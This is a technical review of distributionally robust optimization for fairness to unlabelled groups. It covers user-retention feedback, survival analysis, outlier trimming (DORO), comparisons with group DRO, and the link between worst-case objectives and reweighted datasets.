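Hashimoto and colleagues focused mainly on systems that companies retrain on data from their own users. If a speech recognizer works poorly for people with a certain accent, some of them stop using it. The next model then has less data from them and may work even worse. In the mathematical model of this process, each group keeps a fraction of its users in each round and gains a fixed number of new ones. The higher the group's loss, the smaller the fraction it keeps.

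Training on average loss can make an initially fair model unfair. For example, suppose two groups of equal size are at −1 and 1, the loss is squared error, and a fraction e^(−loss) of users stay. Predicting 0 gives both groups the same loss, but this balance is unstable. If one group becomes slightly larger by chance, the prediction that minimizes average loss moves towards it, more of the other group leaves, and the difference grows. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that if every group's loss stays below a certain threshold, no group's share falls below α. The worst-case loss over the ball is an upper bound on every group's loss, so keeping it below the threshold is sufficient, although they acknowledge that this is hard to verify in practice.

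The first test of this was a simulation in which two groups each gained 1,000 new users per round. One linear classifier was accurate for both groups, but the best classifier for either group alone was right only half the time on the other. With average-loss training, the minority's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds in most runs. With the chi-squared objective, set for a smallest group of 20% of the data, the minority's accuracy stayed at about 80%, and it was about 75% even when the minority made up only 1% of the data.

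In a second experiment, Hashimoto and colleagues trained text-autocomplete systems on 366,361 tweets, which an earlier study had sorted into African-American English and Standard-American English. They used five different mixtures of the two and both training methods, giving ten systems. Each worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk retyped ten tweets with the help of one system, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using it. Hashimoto and colleagues then used the 1,000 responses to simulate many rounds of retraining. For the African-American English tweets, the chi-squared objective raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and the fraction of users who would stay from 0.7 to 0.85, with only a slight decrease for the other tweets.

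These results are encouraging, but the long-run results are simulated, and the "minority users" were workers assigned to retype minority tweets, regardless of their own dialect. The minority users were also more satisfied than the majority, apparently because users particularly valued completions of slang. Part of the benefit was therefore luck, since the training loss did not measure that preference.

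In *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Peet-Pare, Hegde and Fyshe (2022) studied a different kind of feedback, in which people change their own data in response to the model, as loan applicants might. They proved that repeated training against an f-divergence ball settles on a stable model if the objective is smooth and strongly convex and people react only mildly. In synthetic data with a 20% minority, this training raised the minority's accuracy from 54% to about 66%, but lowered the majority's from about 89% to between 69% and 74%. Overall accuracy fell by 11 to 15 percentage points, a large loss relative to the minority's gain, although the two groups' final accuracies were much closer.

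### Predicting survival times

Survival analysis predicts the time until an event such as death. Many studies end before the event happens to everyone, so for some patients the data contain only a minimum survival time. Hu and Chen (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Survival Analysis*, applied Hashimoto and colleagues' method to the Cox model, which gives each patient a risk score. They kept the training formula with the doubled radius.

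The theory of f-divergence balls assumes that each loss depends on one data point, but each patient's Cox loss also depends on the scores of other patients who survived at least as long. Hu and Chen tried two approaches. One uses the Cox losses despite this dependence. The other divides the patients into two halves and compares each patient only with those in the other half.

*Fairness in Survival Analysis with Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Hu and Chen, 2024) extended the work to other models and a larger breast cancer dataset, and added an exact version for the Cox model. The table compares the ordinary Cox model with the simple label-free version. The gap is the largest difference between groups, in per cent, in how accurately the model ranks patients by survival time. The ranking accuracy covers all patients together, and 0.5 corresponds to guessing. The middle column gives the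 smallest gap among Cox models with other fairness penalties, most of which use group labels.

| Dataset and groups | Gap: ordinary | Gap: best penalty | Gap: label-free | Ranking accuracy: ordinary | Ranking accuracy: label-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood proteins, 7,874 people (age) | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.803 | 0.796 |
| Severely ill patients, 9,105 (gender) | 1.43 | 0.97 | 0.44 | 0.603 | 0.573 |
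| Breast cancer, 4,024 (race) | 1.19 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 0.741 | 0.728 |
| Breast cancer, 28,018 (race) | 2.52 | 1.98 | 2.31 | 0.703 | 0.693 |

The label-free method had a much smaller gap than any of the penalties on the three smaller datasets, but this advantage disappeared on the larger breast cancer dataset. The exact version reduced the gap to 1.30 on the breast cancer dataset but increased it from 0.54 to 0.98 on the blood protein data. For neural-network versions of the Cox model on the larger dataset, label-free training barely changed the gap (2.58 compared with 2.60), while a penalty that used the group labels reduced it to 1.05 but also lowered accuracy somewhat.

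A smaller gap also doesn't mean that predictions improved for the worse-off group. Among the severely ill patients, the gap between men and women shrank by 1 percentage point while overall ranking accuracy fell by about 3 points, which suggests that predictions became worse for both. The methods were not entirely label-free either, because Hu and Chen needed group labels to choose their settings. In both studies, they chose the settings that gave each method the smallest gap between groups on validation data, as long as overall ranking accuracy was within 5% of the ordinary model's.

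### Outliers and mislabelled examples

A set that can put weight on any data point will also put weight on errors in the data if their losses are high. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, showed how serious this can be using COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether offenders will reoffend. They trained a small neural network on 5,049 people and measured its accuracy on four overlapping groups (white, non-white, male and female). Training with CVaR or a chi-squared ball gave lower average and worst-group accuracy than ordinary training, and the accuracy fluctuated sharply from one pass through the data to the next. The worst-case loss fell steadily, so the optimization was working as intended.

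Zhai and colleagues then trained an ordinary model, removed the 200 examples with the highest losses, and repeated this until 1,000 were gone. On the remaining data, both robust methods became stable and accurate. This alone doesn't prove that outliers were responsible, because the procedure would also remove correctly recorded people who are hard to predict. More convincingly, when they flipped 20% of the labels in the cleaned data, ordinary training suffered only slightly, but both robust methods again became much less accurate and much less stable.

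Their remedy, DORO, ignores a fraction ε of the data with the highest losses and takes the worst case over the rest. For the ten people with ε = 0.1, it drops the loss of 8, and CVaR at 0.3 of the remaining nine people is (5 + 4 + 0.7 × 3)/2.7, or about 4.11. All the weight now falls on group B. If the 8 was a recording error, the modeller wants it dropped. But if it was correct and belonged to a member of B, with the loss of 5 in A instead, the result would still be 4.11, although B's mean loss would be 5. The containment argument no longer applies, because trimming can remove members of the hidden group.

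DORO's trimmed risk fails subadditivity in the same way as value at risk, so it is neither a coherent risk measure nor a worst case over any fixed set of weights.

Zhai and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee. If at most a fraction ε of the data are outliers, the worst group's loss on clean data is at most the larger of three times the trimmed CVaR and (3/α)σ√(ε/(1 − ε)), where σ bounds the root mean square loss. With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, which they used in some experiments, the second quantity is about 3.0σ. The guarantee adds very little there, because any group with a 10% share already has a mean loss of at most σ/√0.1, or about 3.2σ. With ε = 0.001, the second quantity would be about 0.95σ, which is more useful.

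Outliers also damage the chi-squared objective more than CVaR. If the mean fourth power of the loss is bounded, the unavoidable excess grows as ε^(3/4) for CVaR and ε^(1/4) for chi-squared. Ignoring constants, these are about 0.03 and 0.32 at ε = 0.01.

The main experiments also covered CelebA and CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, each with 16 groups. The table gives average and worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

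| | COMPAS: average | COMPAS: worst | CelebA: average | CelebA: worst | CivilComments: average | CivilComments: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 69.3 | 68.8 | 95.0 | 53.9 | 92.0 | 64.6 |
| CVaR | 68.5 | 68.2 | 82.8 | 66.4 | 89.1 | 63.9 |
| CVaR with trimming | 69.4 | 69.1 | 92.9 | 72.2 | 90.5 | 68.0 |
| Chi-squared | 67.9 | 67.3 | 83.9 | 67.8 | 90.1 | 65.6 |
| Chi-squared with trimming | 69.6 | 69.2 | 82.2 | 68.3 | 90.1 | 67.2 |

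Trimming raised worst-group accuracy in all six comparisons, although several of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The clearest benefit was for CVaR on CelebA, where average accuracy rose by 10 points and worst-group accuracy by almost 6. Even without trimming, both label-free methods did much better than average-loss training on CelebA's worst group, so outliers do not always prevent these methods from helping. The experiments only partly answer Hashimoto and colleagues' open question of whether a method can be both fair to unknown groups and robust to outliers, because a trimming rule that uses losses alone cannot distinguish an error from a genuine member of a small group with an equally high loss.

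### Comparisons with group DRO

On CivilComments, a recent comparison strongly favours group labels. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) measured worst-group accuracy over 16 combinations of identity and label, averaged over 20 runs. CVaR scored 23.0% and a chi-squared ball 24.7%. LV-Group, the paper's proposed extension of group DRO, scored highest. It was 49.4 percentage points above average-loss training, so its worst-group accuracy was at least 49.4%. Its mean accuracy was 6.3 points below that of average-loss training. The methods differed only in their objective and how they approximated it.

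CVaR's 23.0% is far below the 63.9% that Zhai and colleagues report for the same dataset. The setups differed, so the absolute figures are not comparable, but the difference within each study is informative. On Konti and colleagues' income data, group DRO likewise did far better than a single Wasserstein ball.

Group DRO needs group labels for all training and validation examples, and these labels often don't exist (*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, 2026). But most methods that train without group labels still use them to choose settings or decide when to stop training. Zhai and colleagues selected every model in their table by its worst-group accuracy on labelled validation data. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) notes that Just Train Twice and Automatic Feature Reweighting, two popular methods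 that researchers often describe as group-agnostic, also use group labels in this way. *ProME* (2026) trains without group labels but has them available for model selection.

This use of labels matters because worst-group accuracy varies so much during training that someone who can see it can pick a good moment to stop. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy under CVaR had a standard deviation of 21 percentage points from one pass through the data to the next, compared with 9 for average-loss training. Zhai and colleagues tried selecting models by the lowest CVaR or trimmed CVaR on validation data, but the results were unsatisfactory. If the modeller scores validation data by errors alone, Hu and colleagues' theorem rules out any benefit over the ordinary error rate.

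To work around missing labels, *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) estimates groups and uses worst-group accuracy over these estimates to select models and stop training. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation* proposes testing methods with partial knowledge, where the validation data identify some groups but may omit others that matter after deployment. Most modellers are probably closer to this situation than to having complete labels or none.

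### How many data points count

A worst case over a small subpopulation also depends on few data points. A common measure of the effective sample size is n/E[r²], which equals n when all weights are 1. Under the CVaR adversary it is about αn, because only the worst-off fraction α of the n data points has any weight. A chi-squared ball of radius 1/α − 1 also guarantees at least αn, but with Hashimoto and colleagues' squared radius, (1/α − 1)², the guarantee is much weaker, falling from n/10 to n/82 at α = 0.1. For the ten people, the effective sample size is 3 under the CVaR adversary at 0.3 and only 1.9 under the KL adversary.

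When group DRO gives all the weight to its smallest group, the effective sample size is the number of examples in that group, which is 56 on Waterbirds. A CVaR objective with α set to that group's share of the training data would also use about 56 images at a time, chosen because they have the highest losses, whichever group they came from. Leaving out the group labels therefore doesn't avoid the problem of small samples.

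This may explain why the best α in practice can be much larger than the smallest group's share. In CelebA, the smallest of the 16 groups is about 0.8% of the data, but Zhai and colleagues got the best worst-group accuracy from both trimmed methods at α = 0.25. Their algorithm finds the worst-off examples separately in each batch. In a batch of 125 images, 0.8% is one image, while 25% is about 31. The larger α makes training more stable, but the containment argument then covers only groups that make up at least a quarter of the population. The gain for a group of 0.8% is therefore an experimental result without a guarantee.

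### An equivalent reweighted dataset

Słowik and Bottou show that training against a set of distributions is closely related to minimizing an average loss. Suppose that the set contains finitely many distributions and that the expected losses are differentiable. Then at any local minimum of the worst-case objective, some mixture of those distributions has an average loss with zero gradient. If no such mixture existed, moving the parameters in some direction would lower the loss under every distribution at once, so the point would not be a minimum. The result extends to infinite sets under additional conditions, which hold, for example, when all data points lie in a bounded region and the gradient is sufficiently smooth.

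For a convex loss, ordinary training on a suitably reweighted dataset can therefore reach the worst-case solution, as Sagawa and colleagues found for group DRO. This can fail when the loss is not convex. In Słowik and Bottou's example, two distributions have expected losses of tanh(1 + w) and tanh(1 − w), plus a very small multiple of w². The larger of the two losses is lowest near w = 0. The equal mixture has a local maximum there, so training on it would move the model away from the worst-case solution. Słowik and Bottou suspect such cases are rare in large networks. However, if a network fits every training example perfectly, neither the weights nor the worst-case objective changes the training loss.

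The right mixture depends on the loss, the set of distributions and what counts as a fair comparison between groups, so no single dataset is unbiased for every purpose. If one group's photographs came from a poor camera, its loss will be high whatever the model does, and a plain worst-case objective may raise the other groups' losses for a tiny gain in that group. Słowik and Bottou therefore allow the modeller to subtract a constant from each group's loss, such as the lowest loss that a model trained for that group alone can achieve. They also prove a converse result, that any local minimum of a mixture's average loss is a local minimum of a worst-case problem with suitably chosen constants. Even ordinary training thus solves some worst-case problem, so readers learn little from the label "worst-case" until the modeller has justified the constants.

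The simplest reweighting gives every group equal weight. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026), which studies how the groups' shares in the training data affect performance, cites a similar earlier finding that exact balance can be suboptimal.

Without group labels, a modeller cannot correct for differences in difficulty, because they cannot estimate how well a model could do on each group. A group that is inherently hard looks the same as one on which the model could do better. Słowik and Bottou recommend first identifying the groups at risk and finding the best achievable performance for each. If that performance is unacceptable for some group, they advise investigating the cause, such as insufficient data, before using DRO. A label-free search is still useful at the end of their procedure, when the modeller deploys the system on a trial basis and checks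 the cases with the lowest accuracy for groups missing from the list. In the example of ten people, the modeller would start with the person whose loss is 8. That loss could be due to a recording error, or the person could belong to a subgroup of A that nobody had thought to list.
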